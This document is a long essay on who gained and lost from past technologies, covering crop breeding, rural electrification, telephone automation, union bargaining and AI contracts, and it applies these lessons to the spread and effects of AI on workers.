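The rewards for education rose mainly for families with land, since a labourer who weeds another person's field to order gains little from understanding fertilizer. In *Technological Change and the Distribution of Schooling* (2004), Foster and Rosenzweig described a less obvious effect. When landowners' children went to school, landless children could earn more by doing the farm work in their place, so the landless children's own schooling could suffer. Building a school nearby helped landless children more, since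 it lowered the cost of attending. Without a nearby school, a technology that rewards education can widen the gap between children whose parents own property and those whose parents don't.

### How fast AI could displace people

Automatic telephone switching spread so slowly that several generations of young women had time to choose work other than operating switchboards. Inventors had a working automatic system by the early 1890s, yet only 32% of AT&T's telephones used dialling in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last manual exchanges survived until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why a single company needed nearly a century to automate one job.

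AI's abilities are growing at a very different speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year.

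An AI model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone whose projects take 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a regular employee. The tasks are mostly software, and other fields have different horizons. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have no automatic way to score the result. The models were weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests that AI models designed for them to be useful. Even on work that needs judgement, the newest models had risen within a year from clearly below METR's standard to slightly above it.

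Even at the companies that build the models, AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolating the trend gives task lengths 33 times longer than AI handled at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google, when AI has to succeed 80% of the time. The ratios are rough, since the companies and METR set different tasks and judged success differently. But Naam is right that nobody should use METR's chart to predict a date for mass unemployment. OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress from this lower level. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier.

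How many workers AI displaces depends on how fast employers adopt it, up to a limit set by what AI can do. Only about a quarter of American businesses used AI by late 2026, and the share was rising gradually. Suppose employers come to need half as many people in an occupation, and 8% of its workers retire or leave each year. If the change takes thirty years, the workforce shrinks by 2.3% a year, and employers still hire beginners. If it takes five years, the workforce shrinks by 13% a year, so employers hire nobody and also dismiss about one worker in twenty each year.

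The first case is close to what happened with telephones nationally, but there are reasons to expect AI to spread faster. Automating an exchange required new equipment and a dial on every customer's telephone, while an office can adopt AI with an internet connection and some reorganization. A telephone switch also did the same job for its whole life, whereas a firm that already pays for AI gets a more capable model every few months without buying new machinery, so displacement could speed up after a slow start.

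AI also reaches every town at the same time, whereas telephone automation spread from town to town. After automation in Lawrence, an operator could still look for switchboard work in Lowell for another fourteen years, and automation did make older operators more likely to move. A bookkeeper who moves to another city in 2026 will find employers there with access to the same models.

### Retraining and the jobs that remain

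People who lose a long-held job usually take a lasting cut in pay. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s still earned about 25% less several years later than they otherwise would have (*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, 1993). They later estimated that a year at a community college raised the long-term earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by about 9% for men and 13% for women (*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, 2005). With gains of that size, someone whose pay had fallen from $50,000 to $37,500 would get back to between about $41,000 and $42,500 after a year of community college.

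Technical, mathematical and science courses produced most of the gain, and other courses produced very little. Workers chose whether to enrol, so part of the difference may reflect who signed up. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of job programmes in *What Works?* (2018) and found that the average effect was close to zero in the first year but grew over the next two or three.

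Randomized trials have given better results for programmes that train people for particular employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings rose by well over a tenth, and in some programmes by about a third. These programmes screened applicants and mostly served low-paid people, so an insurance clerk of 55 might not do as well. They worked partly because somebody knew which jobs would be open at the end of the course. If METR's trend continued, the length of the software tasks AI can handle would grow a hundredfold during a two-year course, which makes it risky to train for any job done mainly at a computer.

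The biggest difference from the telephone exchanges is that the jobs displaced workers would most naturally move to are also exposed to AI. A mechanical switch could connect calls but could not type, so operators could move to office jobs that were safe from it. Feigenbaum and Gross doubted that any single modern technology would affect as large a group as the operators, but general-purpose models now do parts of the work of customer-service agents, clerks and programmers.

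Office workers displaced by AI would most likely find other jobs in physical work or care. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical office-support job paid about $46,000 a year in 2024. Electricians earned about $62,000 and registered nurses about $94,000, but it takes four or five years to train as an electrician and two to four to qualify as a nurse. Home health and personal care aides need only brief training, but they earned about $35,000, a quarter less than office-support workers.

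There could also be too few jobs for displaced office workers. About 18 million Americans work in office support. If a tenth of them lost their jobs, those 1.8 million people would be more than twice the number of electricians in the country, which is about 800,000. The Bureau expects care aides to gain more than 700,000 jobs in the ten years to 2034, more than any other occupation, but that would absorb fewer than half of those 1.8 million, and employers would have little reason to raise pay with so many applicants. Spinners who turned to handloom weaving faced the same problem, because almost anyone could enter it. But nearly every town needs care workers, so a displaced clerk would not have to move, as cotton pickers did to work in northern factories.

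## Bargaining power and political voice

An employer with plenty of applicants has little reason to share the savings from a machine. Workers do better when the firm would lose money without them, or when a contract or a law gives them a say. Bargaining power can affect both how the firm and its workers divide the savings and which machine the firm buys. The evidence for these two effects differs.

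### Dividing a saving of 100

Suppose a machine would save a firm 100 over its life if wages stayed the same. If the firm and its workers fall out, the firm can still save f by running the machine with other people, and the workers can earn w more than their present pay elsewhere. The rest of the saving exists only if they agree. In the simplest model they split it equally:

workers' gain = w + ½(100 − f − w)

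| Situation | f | w | Workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the present workers can run the machine | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, and other employers offer 20 more | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Replacements could run it fairly well | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| The machine needs no workers | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Workers who would lose their jobs to a machine can still share in the saving if a contract or a law lets them block it. Suppose the machine would save the employer 100, and the workers would lose 30 by moving to worse jobs. If the employer pays the workers 65, each side is 35 better off than without the machine.

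Equal division is only an assumption, and the side that can hold out longer usually gets more. A machine that makes workers essential also strengthens their bargaining position, because a strike leaves expensive equipment idle.

Bargaining power also affects which machine a firm chooses. If workers can claim half the savings from a machine that makes them essential, the firm keeps only 50 of every 100 saved, so it will prefer a machine that saves 80 and needs no workers. Strong workers can even deter investment altogether. Suppose a machine costs 60 and saves 100, and workers can claim half the savings once it is running. The firm would lose 10, so it doesn't buy the machine. If both sides agree beforehand to split the net gain of 40, each gets 20, which is a good reason to settle the terms before the firm invests.

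### Britain before union rights and the vote

British workers had to bargain under hostile laws during early mechanization. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay. Parliament repealed the ban in 1824 but restricted strikers' tactics in 1825. Until 1875, workers could go to prison for leaving before their contracts ended, which made it harder to take a better offer from another employer.

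Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that employers in textiles, iron and coal prosecuted more workers when demand for their products rose, which is when workers should have had the most leverage. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose faster in the counties that had seen more prosecutions. This is good evidence that the law held wages down in the mid-nineteenth century, though it doesn't cover the decades when wages stagnated most.

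Workers had little hope of changing these laws through Parliament. Manchester had no MP of its own until 1832, and the reform of that year gave the vote to only about one man in five. Most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and most in the countryside could not until 1884. In 1808 the Commons rejected the handloom weavers' request for a minimum wage, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death.

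Real earnings were already growing quickly in the 1840s, so workers did not need votes or secure unions for wages to rise. A legal union would not have saved the handloom weavers for long either, because merchants could buy factory cloth instead.

Mule spinners had far more leverage, since a few skilled men could stop a whole mill. During a strike in the 1820s, mill owners tried to weaken the spinners by asking the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that would run without them. His self-acting mule worked, but it only partly weakened the workers' position. The men who minded it kept good pay and a strong union for decades, as William Lazonick described in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979).

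### Strikes along a Swedish power line

Sweden electrified when unions were legal and growing. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) examines how electricity affected strikes in 2,470 parishes. The state had built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned a line to join them. About 192 parishes got power early because they lay between the two plants. The paper compares the change in strikes there with the change elsewhere. Before the line, the two groups had similar numbers of strikes and no difference in trend.

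After a parish was connected, its chance of having at least one strike in a four-year period rose by about 8 percentage points. Molinder and colleagues estimate that the number of strikes rose by about 11%. Because most parishes had no strikes, they added one to every parish's count before calculating this figure, so the true proportional increase was probably larger. By the same measure, strikes for higher pay rose by 10%, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by 3%.

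Most of the strikers were not resisting machines. Among the thousands of strikes in the records, the researchers could identify only two that might have aimed to block new technology. The parishes on the line gained about 11% more workers. The extra strikes came outside farming, in places that were already industrial in 1900. Farm labourers, whose threshing work electric motors could take over, did not strike noticeably more.

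This contrasts with the Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Molinder and colleagues cite research by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth showing that the machines caused the unrest, and that it was worst where workers were poor or had few other job options. People who can't win a strike may turn to destruction or crime instead, as the banditry in India's former landlord districts also suggests.

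The Swedish results have some weaknesses. Connection to other power lines did not increase strikes, which is hard to explain if electricity itself gave workers more leverage. Prices also more than doubled during the First World War, so workers who demanded higher money wages may have been trying to avoid a cut in real pay. The study supports the claim that growing industries gave workers a better chance to bargain, but because it doesn't measure whether the strikers won, it can't show how much of the gain they got.

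### Docks and coal mines

In 1960, Pacific Coast longshoremen, who load and unload ships, sold their power to block machines. Their contracts had limited the size of loads, fixed the number of men in a gang and required the men to handle some cargo twice. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to use labour-saving devices and to stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, employers agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to about $29 million.

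The fund guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay each week if new methods reduced the work, but it paid nothing if trade fell. Employers could deduct up to $13,650 for each day that longshoremen stopped work in breach of the agreement, so the union also gave up some of its power to strike.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, known as A men. It excluded casual workers and B men, who were partly registered and got work after the A men. The agreement banned employers from overloading individual workers. But FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a critical account written soon after the 1966 renewal, describes a faster pace of work, especially in the holds, where B men and casuals did most of the labour. B men and casuals had no vote on the contract. Of those who could vote, 42% opposed the renewal, and it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle.

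The deal was easier to keep because cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the A men seldom needed the guarantee. Air Freight News credits mechanization with major benefits to West Coast ports and says union resistance kept the East and Gulf Coasts from making the same gains. That comparison is weak because the West Coast also faces Asia, where trade was growing fastest. In 1971 the West Coast men went on strike for more than four months, partly over who would handle containers.

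John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, willingly accepted machines in coal mining because he thought a smaller, more productive industry could pay better. Under the national agreement of 1950, mine owners paid 30 cents into a welfare fund for every ton of coal mined, and 40 cents from 1952. The fund paid pensions and built hospitals in Appalachia.

The number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960. Output fell too, from roughly 516 million tons to 416 million, as railways switched to diesel and homes to oil and gas. If output per miner had stayed the same, employment would have dropped by about 19%. It fell by 59%, so machines and the closure of less productive mines account for most of the lost jobs.

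Miners who kept their jobs earned high wages, but the union had won no guarantee of work for the rest. In the early 1960s the fund withdrew health cards from many long-unemployed miners and gave up its hospitals. In both industries, workers who kept their jobs did well, while those with the weakest claim to a job bore most of the losses.

### Did unions make American incomes more equal?

Agreements in two industries can't show how unions affected national inequality. Official surveys didn't regularly record union membership until 1973, after American unions had passed their peak. *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) extends the membership data back to 1936 using about 980,000 responses to opinion polls, mostly by Gallup.

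They found that union households earned about 10 to 22% more than similar households throughout the period, but the makeup of union membership changed. When membership peaked at mid-century, union households were much less educated than others and more often nonwhite. If a household would earn 80 without a union and the average household earns 100, a 15% premium raises its income to 92 and closes more than half the gap. The same premium for a household that would have earned 110 makes incomes less equal.

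Farber and colleagues then estimated unions' effect on inequality in several ways. One method used two sudden increases in union membership, one after Congress protected the right to organize in 1935 and the other after the government favoured unions in wartime industries. All the methods indicated that unions reduced inequality and explained a significant share of its sharp fall between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

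Bunk describes two rival explanations for the broad prosperity that followed. One is that more education increased the supply of skilled workers, which limited their pay advantage. The other, which it associates with Thomas Piketty, is that the war reduced returns on capital. Labour was also scarce during the war. States that received many war orders gained union members and ran short of workers at the same time, so the wartime evidence can't fully separate the effect of unions from the effect of scarce labour. The 1935 law is a better test because unemployment was still very high then.

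Tight labour markets can narrow pay gaps without strong unions. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew showed in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that wages rose fastest for low-paid American workers after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff and only about a tenth of workers belonged to unions. These gains reversed roughly a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980.

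These explanations are compatible in the bargaining formula. A labour shortage raises w, because other employers offer more, and lowers f, because replacements are hard to find. A union lowers f further by getting everyone to stop work together. Unions probably contributed to shared growth after 1945, but the evidence doesn't suggest they could have produced it without strong demand for ordinary workers.

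### Who has a union contract now

Most American workers in jobs that AI can already do have no union. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), include non-members covered by a union contract.

| Occupation | Covered by a union, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Education, training and libraries | 35.9% |
| Police, fire and other protective services | 34.1% |
| Transport and moving materials | 14.1% |
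| Office and administrative support | 9.9% |
| Legal | 8.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 7.6% |
| Business and financial operations | 5.8% |
| Computing and mathematics | 4.4% |
| Sales | 3.1% |
| All employees | 11.2% |

In the private sector as a whole, coverage was only 6.8%. The best-known contracts on AI therefore come from a few unusually organized trades.

Hollywood writers won their first AI protections after a long strike in 2023. Studios may not count AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and they must tell a writer when material they provide came from AI. The 2026 contract keeps these rules. Companies must now also give notice if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the writers' union can ask to discuss payment (WGA, 2026). The union did not win a right to payment or a right to refuse. The main minimum rates rose by 1.5% in the first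 year, compared with 5% in 2023. The studios were making fewer shows, and the union used much of its leverage on health insurance.

Actors face two kinds of imitation, digital replicas of particular performers and "synthetics", which are invented people. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms, which members later ratified. A producer who uses a replica supplied by the actor must pay the actor at least the daily minimum rate. From July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. An earlier agreement for advertisements requires producers to give 48 hours' notice before an actor's work begins if they want to create or use a replica (DLA Piper, 2025).

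Synthetic performers proved harder to bargain over. Observers expected the union to ask for a payment equal to an actor's wage whenever a producer used a synthetic performer. If an actor costs $1,000 a day and a synthetic performer costs $100, the payment would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $1,100, so a producer would choose it only if it were better than the actor. Studios rejected the idea, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

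Producers agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and a replica. The contract doesn't define that phrase. A producer must notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award more than the actor would have earned. The union expects the process to take about a month, and that delay may deter producers more than the requirement to show additional value.

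East and Gulf Coast dockworkers won the strictest limits on automation. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, which will take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, as Fortune (2025) reported. The contract published by USMX, the port employers' association, bans fully automated terminals, remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and the use of AI for clerical work. Employers must agree staffing levels with the union, or go through a set dispute procedure, before they bring in new equipment. An employer that breaks the technology rules can owe $10,000 a day.

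Semi-automated cranes are still spreading. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers must add one job for each of these cranes, which is fewer than the older cranes would need. It also reports that employers want automation partly to make strikes less effective. West Coast employers have more freedom to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a contract in which the union accepts that robotic terminals will displace longshore workers.

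Dockworkers could insist on such terms because ships can't easily go elsewhere and every day of delay is expensive. President Biden also helped them by declining to use his legal powers against the strike, and President-elect Trump publicly backed the union on automation. Importers and shoppers, who had no seat in the talks, may pay for slower ports. Customer-service agents have far less leverage when their employer can send calls to another country.

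### Works councils

Employees can influence their employer's use of technology without a union contract. In Germany, staff in workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council. The employer must consult it about plans to use AI and needs its consent for systems that can monitor staff. Since 2021 the council has also been able to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. Works councils can't call strikes, and they cover only about two in five private-sector workers.

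Councils may therefore do more to change how firms use AI than to raise pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) found a similar pattern for a related institution. German companies that had to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats outsourced less, but there was no effect on wages. These companies also did not invest less, which is some evidence against the fear that giving workers a say will discourage firms from buying new machinery. American law makes it difficult for employers to set up similar councils where there is no union.

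### When AI can do the strikers' work

AI can weaken a strike well before it can permanently replace the strikers. Suppose a new system is worth 100 to an insurance office, which would lose all of that if its clerks walked out. If the firm and the clerks split equally what a strike would destroy, the clerks get 50. If managers using AI could process enough claims during a strike to preserve 60, only 40 would be at stake and the clerks would get 20, even if the firm never dismissed anyone.

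The actors' contract addresses this threat by barring producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Taking away this substitute makes a strike costly to producers again. But the clause covers only replicas, so a studio might try to use synthetic performers instead. The rules on notice and bargaining would slow that down, though nobody has yet tested them in a strike.

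Some workers, such as the electricians and technicians who keep data centres running, will keep their leverage for longer. The people who do the last essential human tasks might win large raises, as the A men did, without helping the people AI has displaced.

Displaced workers can still vote even if no employer needs them, and they could use their votes to demand legal rights over AI or a share of its profits through taxation. But people may have needed another kind of leverage to get the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer men the vote to avoid revolution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may respond less to citizens once they no longer depend on citizens' work or the taxes on it. This forecast has no close precedent, and elections can still remove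 a government that ignores unemployed voters.

Workers have good reason to bargain early, while employers still need them. The longshoremen made their deal before containers had taken over the docks. But the writers', actors' and East Coast dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030, and if AI keeps improving, studios and offices may find it much easier to do without their workers by then. A law or an ownership stake would last longer than a contract, though workers need leverage to win those too.

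## Public provision and who got access

People can lose from a technology they can't use. Colombia's upland rice growers had no suitable new seed, but they still had to sell their rice at the lower price caused by other farmers' new seed. Private suppliers often saw no profit in serving poor or remote users, so access to new crops and electricity depended heavily on governments and foundations.

### Why private companies left people out

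A power line costs about the same per mile regardless of how many people live along it. In 1925 a trade magazine estimated that a mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in the country, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) puts the early cost of a rural line at $2,000 a mile, or $667 for each of three farms. A company that borrowed the money for 25 years at 6% would have needed about $156 a year per mile to repay the loan alone.

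A company may refuse to build such a line even when it is worth building. Suppose connections are worth $90, $50 and $30 a year to the three farms, for a total of $170, which is more than the line costs. A company that charges every farm the same price can collect at most $100, by charging $50 and losing the third farm. By 1930 about 85% of American households outside farming had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms.

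Seed companies found it hard to profit from the new wheat and rice because farmers could save and share the seed. Poor families also find it hard to borrow, so they may go without something that would easily repay its cost.

### Public plant breeding

Aid donors, including the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations, set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960 and a centre for wheat and maize in Mexico in 1967. They wanted to prevent famine, and Western governments also feared rural revolutions. The rice institute's breeders soon made more than 2,500 crosses a year, while India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen.

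Governments provided more than seed. India's programme also included water management, farm chemicals, machinery and credit, according to *Generating toxic landscapes*, an article on cotton farmers in Telangana. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* adds heavy investment in infrastructure and markets. Many governments also paid extension workers to teach farmers how to use the new seeds. This help did not reach everyone equally. In North Arcot, small farmers adopted later because few could afford a pump.

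*Two blades of grass*, by the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates how much 90 developing countries gained from the breeding. For each crop, they identified the date when an international centre first released an improved variety, which was 1965 for wheat and rice. They then compared the yields of crops with and without new varieties in the same country and year, so a drought or fertilizer subsidy that affects all of a country's crops equally does not affect the comparison. Relative to the other crops, a crop's yield was about 9% higher ten years after a release and 75% higher after forty years.

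Next they worked out how much each country stood to gain from the crops it was growing before 1965. For example, if new varieties raised rice yields by 60% and cassava yields by 10%, a country whose harvest was 80% rice and 20% cassava would gain 50%, and a country with the opposite mix would gain 20%. The average country's predicted gain by 2010 was 44%. Finally, they compared income growth in countries with large and small predicted gains, allowing for the share of people who worked in farming.

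"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have cut income per head in the developing world by 17% in 2010. That is $1,273 a person on average, but $392 in today's poorest countries. The calculation doesn't use countries' actual decisions to adopt the seeds, which weakens Moscona's objection that successful countries may have adopted more of them. Countries that relied on wheat, rice and maize also grew no faster than others before 1965. But several rice-growing countries in East Asia built export industries in the same decades, and the estimate may include some of that growth.

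Income per head doesn't show who within a country gained. But the study also finds that higher yields reduced infant mortality, which would be hard to explain if only large landowners had benefited.

### Dry land and Africa

Breeders began with an advantage in wheat, rice and maize because researchers in rich countries had worked on them for decades. Cassava, millet and sorghum, which many African countries depended on, had received much less attention. Improved millet and sorghum mostly did not appear until the 1980s, and their yield gains were modest. Good varieties of most root crops came even later.

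Farms without irrigation also had less to gain from the new wheat and rice. Suppose fertilizer costs a farmer 20 and adds 60 to the value of the harvest in a normal year, but nothing in a drought. An irrigated farm gains 40 every year. A farm that suffers drought one year in three gains 20 on average, but loses 20 in drought years, when the family can least afford it. Not buying the fertilizer may be sensible even though it is profitable on average.

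Africa's growing conditions also vary far more than South Asia's, so a single variety suits fewer farms. Walker and Alwang cite this and poor infrastructure as reasons for slow progress. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, says breeders released modern varieties in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, but farmers did not adopt them. Some of these varieties grew or tasted worse than traditional ones.

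According to the same report, yields in Latin America rose by 132%, and inputs other than seed accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. In sub-Saharan Africa, yields rose by only 11%. Improved varieties alone would have raised them by more than that, but other inputs pulled yields down as farming spread over 88% more land. African farmers who had better seed often lacked the water, fertilizer and roads that made it so productive elsewhere.

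The gap in access to improved crop varieties narrowed over time. Gollin, Parente and Evenson studied eleven crops from 1960 to 2000 in *The Green Revolution: An End of Century Perspective* and found that gains had reached essentially all crops and regions, though to very different extents. But if the test is whether poor farmers became better off in absolute terms within about a decade, a suitable variety that arrived in 1990 came too late for someone farming in 1970.

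### How American farms got power

The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935. It made 25-year loans at about 3% interest, when most such loans cost 6%. Private power companies mostly stayed away because they thought the REA's limits on electricity rates would make rural lines unprofitable. About 90% of the money therefore went to customer-owned cooperatives. A farmer risked only a $5 membership fee. By 1940 the REA had lent more than $277 million to as many as 600 cooperatives, according to Technology Stories' *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*.

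Besides lending the cooperatives money, the Rural Electrification Administration wrote a model law for states to pass and trained managers and bookkeepers. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and brought the cost of a line down to $850 a mile. With loans at 3% interest and three farms to a mile, each farm then had to pay about $16 a year for the line, instead of $52. Cheaper lines alone would have reduced the payment to $22, and cheaper loans alone to $38, so the engineering saved each farm more than the subsidy did.

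The REA still left out the most remote places at first. It wanted its loans repaid, so it favoured areas near existing lines and turned down projects that could not buy power cheaply. This caution kept the programme cheap, and in 1960 fewer than 1% of its loans were more than a month overdue. Even with these limits, more than 90% of farms had electricity by 1950.

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 mostly rural counties during the 1930s, allowing for their distance from the grid and for other government programmes. In counties with REA loans, the value of output per farm fell by about 5% over the decade. Without the loans, it would have fallen by about 10%. The loans had little effect on shops and factories. As a check, they also looked for differences in the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found none after allowing for the counties' other characteristics.

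Lewis and Severnini studied the spread of the electricity grid from 1930 to 1960 by comparing counties at different distances from newly built power plants. Farmers' demand hardly affected where companies put the plants, since a typical plant could produce ten times as much power as all its rural neighbours could use. Electricity raised the price of farmland and houses but had no clear effect on local incomes. They infer from the land prices that an average rural household would have given up 24% of its annual income for electricity. About 60% of this value came from better living conditions at home. A washing machine saved roughly nine hours a week, and a pump saved the family from carrying water.

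The 24% figure depends on a model in which people move freely between counties, so it is less certain than the rise in land prices. Counting only income would still have missed most of the benefit. Because land prices rose, owners gained more than tenants, who paid higher rents for electrified homes.

### Connection without much gain

Results from rural Kenya were much less encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) studied 150 communities that had a transformer nearby but where most homes had no connection. They offered randomly chosen communities different prices for a connection, with eight weeks to pay.

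| Price of a connection | Households that accepted |
|---|---|
| $398 (regular price) | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | about 96% |

They estimate from these choices that households valued a connection at $147 on average. Supplying one cost $1,226 on average, and would have cost about $739 even if everyone in the community had connected at once. Newly connected homes used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 190 in Nairobi. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in assets, spending, health or children's test scores after about 16 months or after about 32.

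Lack of credit explains some of the low demand. When asked about a hypothetical price of $171, 58% of households said they would accept, but only 27% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Even the answers given without a deadline imply an average value of only about $447. The $147 also reflects what poor people could pay, since a family with little cash can't offer much even for something that would greatly improve its life.

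More time might not have helped the programme. Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 communities in Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived and found that almost half of the households were still unconnected. Electricity use was low and had not grown.

India's experience suggests that village size matters. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) studies a national electrification programme that began in 2005 and reached more than 400,000 villages. At first, only villages with a neighbourhood of at least 300 people qualified, so the study compares villages just above and just below that cutoff. Those just above it got more electricity, but three to five years later their spending per head was at most about 2% higher.

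They also estimated the annual return over 20 years from connecting a whole village, which was 0% for a village of 300 people, 13% for one of 1,000 and 33% for one of 2,000. Larger villages cost less per person to connect, and they were the only ones where the researchers found signs that businesses grew. The 33% is uncertain, because the estimated effect on spending in larger villages ranges from a fall to a tripling.

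Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) attribute the conflicting results on electrification partly to differences in methods and in the populations studied. For example, the American value comes from land prices over decades, while the Kenyan value comes from offers that expired in eight weeks. But some of the difference between the two values is probably real. From 1934, American families could get federal help to borrow for wiring and appliances, and many farmers sold milk and eggs that electric machines helped them produce. A Kenyan household with one light bulb and no customers for a new business had much less use for an electricity connection.

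### Who can use AI

AI companies have had more reason than power companies to serve people with little money. They don't need to build a new line to reach someone who already has a phone and an internet connection. A short conversation costs so little that a company can give it away and hope to sell a subscription or advertising later. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, or about 15% of the world's population if each user is a different person. Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

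AI use is still uneven between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The International Telecommunication Union's *Facts and Figures 2025* put internet use at 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. A free chatbot doesn't directly help the other 77%, who still need someone to build the network.

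Language creates a further gap. Developers have far less text in Yoruba than in English to train on, much as breeders had less research on cassava than on wheat. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, so customers who pay by the token pay more to use some languages. This gap should be easier to close than the one in seeds, because a single model can serve many languages and developers can redesign how text is split into tokens. OpenAI did so in 2024 and cut the tokens needed for Gujarati by more than three quarters.

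### Restrictions on the strongest models

The crop centres gave most new varieties to researchers in every developing country at about the same time. By contrast, in 2026 the American government began to control who could use the strongest AI models, and when. Lawfare describes the changes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

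Companies restrict access too. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

There are serious security reasons for such limits, since a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The limits also affect who gains, because a firm that gets a model before its rivals can cut its costs while prices are still high, like the early adopters on Cochrane's treadmill. So far the delays have been short, and open-weight models limit how long anyone can keep an ability exclusive. Longer restrictions would be harder on foreign users, who have no vote on American export rules.

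### From having AI to gaining from it

Most people who have access to AI don't yet use it much at work. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. If daily use makes a worker 10% more productive and occasional use adds nothing, the average gain across all workers is 1.6%. Counting every user as a daily user would put it at 5.3%.

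Firms show a similar gap. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that only 37% saw any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Research on programmers, reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), may help explain why. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as firms still had to do the other work needed to turn code into a product.

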